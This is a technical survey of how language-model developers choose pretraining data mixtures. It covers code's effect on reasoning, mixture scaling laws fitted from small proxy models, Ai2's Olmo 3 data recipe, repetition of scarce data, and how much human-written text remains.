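The flat scores are compatible with Hamidieh and colleagues' exponent of 0.18. A model can slowly get better at predicting a correct program while every program it writes still fails, since one wrong token can break a program. Across their 52 models, loss on the reference solutions correlated only moderately (−0.54) with the share of HumanEval problems solved.

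### Does code improve reasoning?

Developers have long included code in the training data of models that weren't meant for programming, partly in the hope that it would improve general reasoning. Experiments from 2024 gave some support for this. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Cohere compared a model trained on text alone with one trained first on half code and half text, and then on mostly text. The model trained with code scored 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and about 4% higher on world knowledge.

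The order of training mattered a great deal. A model that had half code throughout gained only 3.2% in reasoning over the text-only model. The model that finished on text scored 22% higher than the half-code model on world knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web markup and formatted documents as code, and these contain a lot of ordinary prose.

Petty and colleagues ran two versions of their experiment on models with 374 million parameters. In one, code replaced some of the text within a fixed total of 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all the text and added code. Both versions improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into logical formulas, but hurt performance on some tests of general knowledge and of language, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. Since the second version removed no text, the harm there came from adding code rather than from training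 on less text.

For *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens that separated standalone programs from code mixed with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They removed either the standalone programs or the mathematics and replaced what they removed with more of the remaining data. Their dense model, which uses all 5 billion of its parameters on every token, scored as follows.

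| Test (% correct) | Full mixture | No standalone code | No mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.8 | 25.0 | 49.4 |
| Programming, average | 35.4 | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| Mathematics, average | 45.1 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

Removing a subject from the training data greatly lowers scores on tests of that subject. The model trained without standalone code still solved a quarter of the HumanEval problems, presumably because its data included code inside explanations. The C4 models' data contained hardly any such code. Most other scores rose by a point or two when code was removed, as one would expect if code mainly takes up space that other text could use.

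Zhao and colleagues emphasise a larger effect in their main model, a mixture of experts, which scored 14% lower on mathematics with standalone code than without it. Some results differ between their models, although they consider the trends consistent. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, code lowered the main model's score by 47% but raised the scores of both models that use all their parameters. Training on mathematics improved the main model's results in competitive programming and worsened its ability to work out what a program does. Both effects were reversed in the 5-billion-parameter model. The evidence that subjects compete with each other is therefore much weaker than the evidence that training on a subject improves results on tests of that subject.

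Zhao and colleagues think that the reasoning gains in earlier studies came from text that combines code or formulas with explanation. This would explain why studies that defined code broadly found bigger benefits. But they kept this mixed text in both arms of the code experiment and never tested removing it, so their explanation remains an inference.

Some indirect evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to recognise the layout of code and used it to pick out mathematical text with a similar step-by-step structure. Replacing part of the mathematics data with these samples, without adding tokens, raised the average mathematics score by about 18% and lowered the programming score by about 1%. The selected samples were about five times as long as the ordinary ones, so length may account for some of the gain.

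Hamidieh and colleagues found that code and mathematics help more together than the sum of their separate effects, which seems to conflict with the findings above. But their law describes the combined effect across 11 benchmarks, only one of which tests mathematics, and their mathematics category also contains code. Adding interactions like this one between domains raised the median R² only from 0.906 to 0.912, so their results give little reason to prefer the more complicated law.

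The studies agree most about everyday physical knowledge. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. At 1 billion parameters, a higher share of code correlated with lower scores on HellaSwag (−0.94) and on PIQA, which asks about handling ordinary objects (−0.77). Zhao and colleagues' main model also scored about 2% worse on both tests when its training data included code. The positive correlations in *The Magic Correlations*, such as 0.51 for a test of social situations, could easily be due to chance because there were only nine mixtures.

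How easily a model learns a type of data is also a poor guide to whether that data will help with other tasks. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes experiments that varied only 30% of the mixture. Fourteen of 27 tasks improved detectably with more of their own data, but the task families that models learned best were not the ones that helped most with code. An automatic scheduler that adjusted the mixture using the training loss cut the share of the source closest to code to below 5% within 5,000 steps. The model trained with this scheduler finished behind all three models trained on fixed mixtures.

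### How few mixtures the results rest on

The 52 models in Hamidieh and colleagues' fit were trained on mixtures of eight domains, but two patterns account for 95% of the differences between those mixtures. One is the share of code, and the other is the combined share of books, science and law, which tend to rise and fall together. The fit therefore provides little evidence about the effect of books separately from that of science. Mathematics never exceeds a few per cent of any of these mixtures, yet the mixture predicted to be best for HumanEval was half mathematics.

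The models are also small. When Hamidieh and colleagues refitted the law using only models with at least a billion parameters, the 13 largest coefficients all kept their signs, but four were no longer distinguishable from zero. A frontier model might also learn a subject from the small amount of material on it that remains in a corpus after removal.

Removing all code also doesn't test the choice developers face, since they all plan to include some in their frontier models and need to decide how much. A developer with Llama 3's 17% might be choosing between 15% and 25%. Aryabumi and colleagues trained models on six shares of code from zero to 100%. Programming scores rose steadily with the share, while reasoning and world knowledge scores were highest at intermediate shares. The right share therefore depends on how much a developer values each ability.

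## Predicting the best data mixture from small runs

To decide, for example, whether code should make up 15% or 25% of a frontier model's training text, developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose the large model's mixture. Training the large model on each candidate mixture would cost too much. In published tests, mixtures chosen this way beat ones picked by hand. But the best mixture changes as models grow, and the tests were run well below frontier scale.

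### From many small models to one mixture

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the usual procedure. A developer typically goes through these steps:

1. Divide the text into domains. A domain can be a source, such as GitHub, or a topic within a source, such as web pages about politics.
2. Train a set of small proxy models, each on a different mixture, and measure their loss on chosen tests.
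3. Fit a formula that predicts the loss from the shares.
4. Search for the shares with the lowest predicted loss, ruling out any that would need too many copies of a scarce source.
5. Train the large model on those shares, or first use a scaling law to adjust them for its size.

RegMix, a well-known version of this method, trained 512 proxy models on mixtures of 17 domains and fitted decision trees to the results. Far fewer runs can be enough. Chen and colleagues found that the number needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and recommend about three per domain.

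DoReMi needs only one or two proxy runs. While the small model trains, DoReMi gives more weight to the domains where that model performs worst relative to a reference model. The large model then trains on the resulting mixture.

### An exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed a formula for the third step. For a fixed model size and number of tokens, it predicts the loss on domain i as

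L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

Here r_1 to r_M are the M training domains' shares of the data, and they add up to 1. The constant c_i is the part of the loss on domain i that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i scales the rest. Each coefficient t_ij describes how training on text from domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means the text lowers that loss.

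They found this form by training models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as that domain's share rose. A power law, the usual form in scaling laws, would have predicted an infinite loss at a share of zero.

With three domains, they fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses of eight others. The average error on GitHub code was 0.04, compared with 0.88 for a guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses in the fit. Most coefficients between different domains were close to zero, so the loss on each domain depended mainly on its own share of the mixture.

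### A worked example with two domains

Suppose a laboratory trains three small models on code and web pages and measures these losses (the numbers are invented):

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.368 | 2.912 | 2.140 |
| 50% | 1.135 | 2.984 | 2.060 |
| 75% | 1.050 | 3.103 | 2.077 |

The loss on code falls by 0.233 between the first two models and by 0.085 between the last two, about 37% as much. In an exponential curve, equal steps always shrink by the same ratio, so three runs are enough to fix the curve for each domain. With r as the share of code, the curves are

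loss on code = 1.0 + e^(−4r)

loss on web pages = 2.8 + 0.5 × e^(−2(1−r))

The average loss is lowest where one more percentage point of code lowers the loss on code as much as it raises the loss on web pages. That happens at r = (2 + ln 4)/6, or 56% code, where the predicted average is 2.057.

This is only 0.003 better than the model with 50% code. Any share of code between 45% and 65% comes within 0.01 of the minimum, so a small mistake in the shares makes little difference here. The laboratory's priorities matter more. If it cares three times as much about web pages as about code, the best share of code drops from 56% to 38%.

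A bigger model could also have a different best mixture. If the extra size halves the reducible part of both losses, the best share of code stays at 56%. If it halves only the reducible part of the code loss, the best share falls to 45%. Even then, keeping 56% would raise the average loss by only 0.006.

### Extrapolating to a larger run

Ye and colleagues allowed for such shifts by extrapolating each mixture separately. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures of the open RedPajama corpus for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they extended the loss curves to 100 billion tokens and extrapolated across sizes to a model with 1 billion parameters. They fitted the exponential law to the 20 predicted losses and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

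A 1-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture reached the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the steps. By the end of its run, it matched a model trained 48% longer on the default mixture. The 48% was estimated by extending the default model's loss curve, not by training the longer run. Both figures imply a data multiplier of about 1.4 to 1.5 from changing the mixture alone.

The chosen mixture also gave a lower loss than DoReMi's, but Ye and colleagues' method had an advantage because it optimised for the test text, which DoReMi does not use.

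By the 6ND rule, the small runs together took about six times as much compute as the run they were meant to improve. A search like this saves compute only if a developer can apply the result to a much larger model.

### Model size inside the formula

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the shares, the model size and the amount of data into one formula. Their work, led from Apple, gives two versions. The additive law is

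L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, h_1 to h_k are the domain shares, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. Each domain has two fitted numbers, C and γ, which describe how much its text reduces the loss on the target. Because the shares appear in a term that does not include N or D, the best mixture is the same for every model size and amount of data.

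The joint law keeps that term and also lets the mixture change A and B:

A = (C′_1 h_1 + … + C′_k h_k)^γ′, with a similar expression for B

In the joint law, the value of extra parameters or tokens depends on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale. With seven domains, the joint law has 33 numbers to fit, compared with 19 for the additive law.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 60 mixtures at each size. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures.

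| Domain | Error, additive law | Error, joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (cleaned web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law has a slightly lower average error but does worse on five of the seven domains, so this experiment gives little evidence that the best text mixture depends on scale. Hamidieh and colleagues proposed that the mixture changes the slope of the scaling curve, but when Shukor and colleagues let the mixture change the exponents α and β too, the average error for text fell only from 1.30% to 1.21%.

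An error of about 1% can exceed the differences a developer is trying to detect. In the two-domain example, 1% of the loss is 0.02, while the best mixture's loss is only 0.003 lower than the 50% mixture's. A law can still rank the mixtures correctly if its predictions are all too high or all too low by a similar amount.

The fitting runs took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs, four times as much as training one of the 7-billion-parameter models. That is less than 0.1% of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B, so a frontier developer could easily spare it.

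### Does the best mixture stay best?

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) identifies rank invariance as the core assumption of RegMix. Rank invariance means that the order of mixtures from best to worst is largely the same for small and large models.

Mixture rankings roughly hold over modest increases in model size. Chen and colleagues trained proxy models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. They note that RegMix's "1M" proxies have closer to 15 million parameters in its public code. A correlation of 0.9 across many different mixtures shows that small models can identify bad mixtures, but it is weaker evidence that they can pick the best of several good ones.

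Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, tested a larger jump. Their law, called CAMEL, treats training as dividing a model's limited capacity among several hidden domains:

L = C + Σ K_i / (w_i^α_i × M^β_i)

M is the model size and w_i is the weight of hidden domain i in the mixture. Each domain has its own exponent β_i, so some losses fall faster than others as the model grows. When Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a mix of mathematics and reference text, the loss on mathematics fell quickly at medium sizes, while much of the improvement on reference text came at larger sizes.

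They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with 12 million to 150 million active parameters, then trained a model with 1.2 billion active parameters (55 billion in total) on each method's recommended data mixture.

| How the mixture was chosen | Weighted average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| By hand, from recipes tried on the large model | 49.6% |
| Best mixture for small models, reused unchanged | 51.4% |
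| Ye and colleagues' law | 51.9% |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 52.6% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% |

Reusing the small models' best mixture gained 1.8 points over the hand-picked mixture, and using CAMEL's gained another 1.8. CAMEL's lead over Shukor and colleagues' law is only 0.6 points and isn't consistent across benchmarks. Its mixture scored 3 points higher on programming but nearly 3 points lower on competition mathematics.

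CAMEL predicts that larger models should get a larger share of reference text, such as textbooks, and a smaller share of mathematics and code. If so, a developer who copied a small model's mixture would give a large model too much code. The previous section estimated that the advantage of having code grows with scale, but that estimate compared a normal amount of code with none. Having some code can therefore matter more to a larger model even if its best share of code is smaller.

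Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason for such shifts. They assume that all domains share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has many rare skills of its own. A model can learn only so many skills, so learning more of one domain's rare skills leaves less room for another's. If nothing else mattered, the best training mixture would match the developer's weights for each domain in the final test.

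The best data mixture usually doesn't match the domain weights in the test data, and Dai and Zheng attribute the difference to noise. A model learns a skill imperfectly if it has seen few examples, so it helps to give extra weight to domains that are harder to learn. This noise shrinks as the amount of data grows, so in their model, more data at a fixed model size moves the best mixture towards the test weights.

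They checked this by fitting their law to models with 200 million parameters and predicting the best mixture for one with 700 million. The predicted mixture gave a lower loss than the best mixture for the small models. In another test, they extrapolated from 122 million parameters to 1 billion. Their mixture matched the loss of the mixture from Shukor and colleagues' additive law, even though that law had also been fitted to larger models, including some at the target size.

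No formula is clearly best. Dai and Zheng's law had an error of 1.5% on 64 models with 17 domains, compared with 2.2% for the additive law and 7.0% for the exponential one. But Chen and colleagues, who predicted benchmark answers instead of domain losses, found that a version of the exponential law worked best. They also found that the ranking of formulas depends on the number of proxy runs, which helps explain why each new study has favoured a different one.

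*Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework that combines runs of different sizes and compute requirements without assuming a single formula. Bayesian methods like this estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and use it to choose the next run, such as a small run on an unexplored mixture or a large run on a promising one. Chen and colleagues tested a related technique, Gaussian process regression, and found that it predicted less accurately than the exponential law once they had 75 or more runs. But they gave every method randomly chosen runs, so their test doesn't measure the benefit of choosing each run based on earlier results.

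The larger uncertainty is whether these results hold for much larger models. Shukor and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models used about 1/6,000 of Llama 3 405B's compute, and the models Dai and Zheng tested were even smaller. A shift in the best mixture could be hard to detect over a tenfold increase in model size but substantial over a thousandfold increase.

### Lower loss and better benchmark scores

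The mixture that minimises loss may not give the best benchmark scores. Shukor and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss across the seven training domains, and another on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality set of example conversations. Each model did best on the loss it was meant to minimise, but the model optimised for OpenHermes scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 32% for the other.

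The model trained on the corpus's standard mixture scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on four-choice questions. The choice of mixture mattered a lot on some tests, but on several easier benchmarks all four 7-billion-parameter models scored within two or three points of one another.

Small proxy models often do no better than chance on benchmarks, so developers can't rely on optimising those scores. Chen and colleagues instead measured the models' loss on the correct answers to 52 benchmark tasks. They fitted a separate curve for each task, which worked better than fitting one curve to the average.

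Li and colleagues add a step that converts loss into accuracy. They fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k_1 L_1 + … + k_n L_n + B))

L_1 to L_n are losses on more than 200 sets of text, because a benchmark such as MMLU may draw on several abilities at once. This approach predicts scores well, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark.

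### How Ai2 chose the mixture for Olmo 3

Developers of the largest models reveal little about how they choose their data mixtures. Llama 3's mixture, published in 2024, was 17% code. Shukor and colleagues cite it as an example of choosing shares by trial and error. Ye and colleagues observe that most developers don't disclose their criteria in detail. The companies with the strongest closed models have generally named the kinds of data they use, such as public web pages and licensed text, but not their shares.

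The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is much more open. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 built the training data for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. Ai2 then sorted the web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels.

To choose each domain's share of the data, Ai2 trained about five proxy models per domain, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens each. For 24 topics, that is around 120 models, which together use less than 1/10,000 of the compute of the final 32-billion-parameter run. Ai2 then fitted a curve for each benchmark task and searched for the mixture with the lowest average loss, capping most domains at four to seven repetitions.

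The data kept changing while this work went on. Ai2 therefore mixed in three rounds, each time freezing the shares it had already chosen and treating them as a single domain:

- The first round set the web topics and the shares of the main sources. Ai2's own web data wasn't ready, so it used an older web corpus and assumed that the preferences would carry over.
- The second round set the mix of programming languages, with code fixed at 25% of the test mixture.
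- The third round added the topics of the academic PDFs, which arrived late.

Chen and colleagues later tested this shortcut over five changes to the data, ending with 64 domains. Reusing earlier shares kept 95% of the benefit of recomputing the whole mixture after each change, with 74% fewer proxy runs. Training on the best mixture found this way took about a third as many steps as training on the domains in proportion to their natural sizes.

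The final mixture looked like this:

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens used | Share of mixture | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
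| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The supply of text limits some of these shares. Even seven copies of every mathematical web page would make up only about 4% of the mixture. Chen and colleagues found that the cap on repetition also affects other domains. With a tight cap, the formula gives more weight to literature, apparently because the cap limits the supply of more useful text, such as pages about software.

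Within the web pages, the method gave much more weight to science and software. In tests on 1-billion-parameter models, the new topic shares lowered the average loss on benchmark answers by 0.056 bits per byte. Loss rose on 13 of the 54 tasks, but by no more than 0.035 bits per byte on any of them.

Ai2 also took more text from the higher quality levels within each topic, repeating the best pages up to seven times and discarding the worst. It set these quality weights with a separate procedure that preserved the topic shares, not with the proxy models.

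Chen and colleagues found that the mixture with the lowest loss predicted by their fitted formula did worse in 1-billion-parameter models than one chosen with a penalty for straying too far from the domains' natural sizes. A search for the minimum tends to find mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates, and the penalty reduces that risk.

### Midtraining

After pretraining Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained it on another 100 billion tokens with a very different mixture. This stage, called midtraining, lets a developer use small, high-quality sources that would have little effect if spread across the whole run.

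| Kind of text | Pretraining | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76% | 27% |
| Academic PDFs | 14% | 5% |
| Code | 7% | 20% |
| Mathematics, including arXiv papers | 3% | 19% |
| Questions and answers | none | 14% |
| Worked reasoning | none | 8% |
| Instructions and replies | none | 6% |

Ai2 midtrained its previous models on mixes of 50 billion, 100 billion and 300 billion tokens, repeating smaller sources in the larger mixes to keep the proportions roughly constant (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

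To set the midtraining mixture for Olmo 3, Ai2 tested candidate sources one at a time instead of using the proxy-model formula. It continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion tokens of web pages, then compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. Ai2 considered 25 mathematics sources in 80 such tests, some with a simpler design, and kept five.

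In these tests, some types of data raised one score but lowered another. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered the score on school arithmetic from 22.4% to 21.2%. Worked reasoning raised the HumanEval programming score from 7.9% to 19.5% but lowered MMLU from 55.2% to 53.7%.

Ai2 tested promising sources in five rounds of full 100-billion-token trials. It also briefly trained the resulting models on instructions to check that the gains would survive later stages. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average benchmark score rose from 49.7 to 53.1. The topic shares that had helped in pretraining brought no improvement in midtraining, so Ai2 dropped them. The best mixture may therefore differ between training stages.

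Some of the gains come from text that closely resembles the benchmarks. Ai2 generated 100 new problems, with solutions and discussions, from each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In a short test, these raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The gain may reflect better general mathematical ability, more familiarity with one style of problem, or both. Ai2 also found exact benchmark questions in several public datasets and removed them, which lowered scores on some benchmarks and left others unchanged.

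Midtraining uses only 100 billion tokens but has a large effect on the model's scores. In one trial, Ai2 left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the model scored 27.5 on mathematics and 11.9 on code. In another, it left out questions and instructions, and the model scored 60.8 on mathematics and 35.6 on code, but 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science, compared with 78.1 for the first model. The model trained on the fifth-round mix scored 57.3 on mathematics, 31.2 on code and 77.4 on those questions. Ai2 judged this a healthy balance, but a developer who wanted a programming assistant could reasonably have chosen a different mix.

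## Repeating scarce data and writing synthetic data

A developer who wants more of a scarce source can train on it repeatedly or have a language model write more text, known as synthetic data. Ai2 had so few mathematical web pages for Olmo 3 that it repeated them several times. Developers can repeat a source within a large mixture more times than the usual rule of four passes suggests, but the best number of passes in recent tests ranges from 3 to about 30. Training on web pages that a language model has rewritten has also brought clear gains, though so far mostly in small models.

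### Too little exposure or too many repeats

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested how much scarce data can be repeated, using more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. They mixed a small target source, such as German web pages, with a generic source that never ran out, such as English web pages. Other targets included French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The models had 101 million to 805 million parameters.

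The model doesn't learn German well if the mixture contains too little of it, but if the mixture contains too much, the model sees the same pages so often that it starts to memorise them, and its loss on new German pages rises. This overfitting began after about the same number of passes over the German data, regardless of how the model reached that number, so a share of German that was safe with a large German corpus could be harmful with a small one.

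The best number of passes over the scarce data grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner but still achieved a lower loss. The number of passes doesn't have to be exact. In a test with Wikipedia and scientific papers, a wide range of counts did at least as well as the best count did with 10% less compute.

Repeated text is still a poor substitute for new text. Even with the best mixture for each amount of German, the 539-million-parameter model averaged 38.8% on seven German benchmarks with 50 million German tokens, compared with 42.6% with a billion.

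### From passes to a share of the mixture

The number of passes r depends on the target's share of the mixture h, the length of the run and the size of the target source:

r = h × D_total / D_target

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of a scarce source and plans a run of 10 trillion tokens. Fifteen passes through the source come to 1.5 trillion tokens, so it should make up 15% of the mixture. If the developer then doubles the run to 20 trillion tokens and keeps the share at 15%, the run will make 30 passes through the source. Staying at 15 passes requires cutting the share to 7.5%.

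The same number of passes can therefore mean very different shares of the training data. With 50 million German tokens, the best share Sedova and colleagues found was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares work out to about 20 passes.

### A scaling law that discounts repeats

The mixture laws in the previous section assume that no source runs out. Sedova and colleagues replace the number of target tokens with a smaller effective number:

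D_T = D_target × [1 + r_1 × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r_1))]

The first pass counts in full and each later one counts for less. The fitted constant r_1 sets how quickly the value fades. If it were 10, then 15 passes would be worth as much as 8.5 times the amount of fresh text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 times. They then add the generic text and predict the loss on the target:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

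L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Here τ is the value of a fresh target token relative to a generic one, and γh is a penalty that grows with the target's share. E, A and α are fitted constants, as in other scaling laws. A longer version of the formula includes model size.

A mixture can tolerate more repetition than a single source because of the generic term. Generic tokens are always new, so the effective data keeps growing after the model has little left to learn from the target source. Sedova and colleagues also describe generic text as a regulariser, meaning it makes the model less likely to memorise.

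The law also shows when to stop. Raising the target's share replaces fresh generic tokens with repeated target tokens, which helps as long as a repeated token is worth more than the generic token it replaces. If one ignores the penalty, the two are worth the same at

r = 1 + r_1 × ln τ

With r_1 at 10 and τ at 5, both invented values, the best number of passes is 17.

The law can help choose a share, but it doesn't describe overfitting. In its formula, the effective data at a fixed share can only grow as the run continues, so the predicted loss never rises. The measured loss did rise in runs with heavy repetition.

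Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each run and tested it on the second half. In the median case, using its recommended share instead of the best share wasted 26% of the training tokens. Using a version of the law that counted repeats as new text wasted 88%. The law's predictions were less reliable for a model larger than any in the fit, and following them wasted 24% of the tokens for mathematics and 58% for German.

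### Why other studies found lower limits

The common advice to stop at about four passes comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and co-authors, which repeated a single source with nothing else in the mixture. Up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Useful gains continued until about 16 passes, and by 40 there were none.

The figures of 4 and 15–20 passes differ partly because they measure different things. Up to 4 passes, repeated text is almost as useful as fresh text. The higher figure is where more repetition stops helping a developer who has no more fresh text. It is more comparable to the range of 16 to 40 passes in the 2023 results, so it is weak evidence that mixing raises the limit.

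In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance also mixed a scarce source with fresh web pages, but found much lower numbers. Their scarce sources were larger relative to the run, which may explain much of the difference.

| Study and source | Unique tokens as a share of the run | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues, Wikipedia and papers, small sample | 1/250 | about 30 |
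| Sedova and colleagues, Wikipedia and papers, large sample | 1/10 | below 7 |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics | 1/40 to 1/10 | 5–6 |
| Li and colleagues, code | 1/40 to 1/10 | 4–5 |
| Li and colleagues, Wikipedia or medical text | 1/40 to 1/10 | 3–4 |

A source that makes up a tenth of the run would fill 70% of the mixture after seven passes, leaving little room for other data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best number of passes hardly changed across the source sizes Li and colleagues tested. It depended mainly on the subject. Four passes through a quarter as much mathematics were almost as good as one pass through the full amount, while results with Wikipedia got clearly worse after more than two passes.

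They also found that a model tolerates fewer passes if the developer lowers the learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment, early in the run. Both studies kept the rate constant in their main experiments. Many developers lower it towards the end of a run, so their models may tolerate somewhat fewer passes than the studies found.

How model size affects the best number of passes depends on whether the training run also gets longer. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained every model on the same 100 million target tokens, which made up 80% of the mixture. On mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes worked better than 8 at 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, with half the training tokens.

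Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the amount of data fixed. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, the best number of passes rose slightly. The second setup is closer to how developers scale up, so a number of passes that is safe for a small model is probably safe for a large one with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Matching repetition in small tests

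Scarce sources can also make the small runs that developers use to choose a mixture misleading. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles with web pages. They used a test run one-sixteenth as long as the real one to estimate what share of Wikipedia text would give a 1.17-billion-parameter model the lowest loss on new Wikipedia articles. The estimate was off by 85 percentage points because the short run made far fewer passes through the articles than the real run would.

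Also cutting the set of articles to one-sixteenth, so that the number of passes matched, reduced the error to 10 points. Extrapolating from two unmatched tests of different lengths did about as well, with an error of 9 points, but used 19% of the real run's tokens instead of about 6%. For a 30-million-parameter model, however, the single matched test was further off than the unmatched one.

### Repetition by accident

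Some repetition is unintended, because the software that removes duplicates misses some copies. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm by drawing 10% of the training tokens from a repeated set of ordinary web pages. They kept that share fixed and varied the number of repeats, so more repeats meant a smaller set.

Repeated data did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was between 100 and 155 repeats, with a compute multiplier of 0.67 relative to training without repeats. Repeating a tiny set thousands of times did less harm, and so did repeating a large set a few times.

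Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats, with the number falling from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. Extending the fitted trend to 7 billion parameters puts the worst point at about 8 repeats, within the range developers use on purpose. However, that is a twentyfold extrapolation, and above about 60 billion parameters the formula gives a meaningless result of less than one repeat. Li and colleagues' results are more reassuring for deliberate repetition. They compared one, two and four passes through mathematics data at a fixed share of the mixture and found little effect on the loss for news or scientific papers.

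### How much human text is left

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, from June 2024, estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training and accounts for training on it several times.

Llama 4 Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly twice as many as Llama 3 405B or Trinity Large and a tenth of the central estimate. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times Behemoth's compute would need ten times as many tokens, or about 300 trillion.

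The best text will run short much earlier. Mohri and colleagues note that DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered web corpus, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, while the collection it came from has 240 trillion. Training on as many tokens as Behemoth did would take about eight passes through the filtered corpus.

New web pages add to the stock, but AI wrote some of them. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by the firm Graphite, which found that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* found significant signs of AI authorship on 9% of English-language pages sampled in June 2026. The figures are compatible because Graphite counted only new articles and lists, while Pew sampled web pages more generally. Both studies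 rely on detection software, which has trouble with text that people and AI wrote together.

### Strict filters and long runs

Patel and Han argue that strict filtering suits small models better than large ones. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb it and still learn from the good text. A large model also needs more training tokens, so strict filtering would mean repeating the surviving text dozens of times.

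They add that developers often train models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 60 trillion tokens, or about 16 passes through DCLM-Baseline. Patel and Han did not test this argument, but other experiments support much of it.

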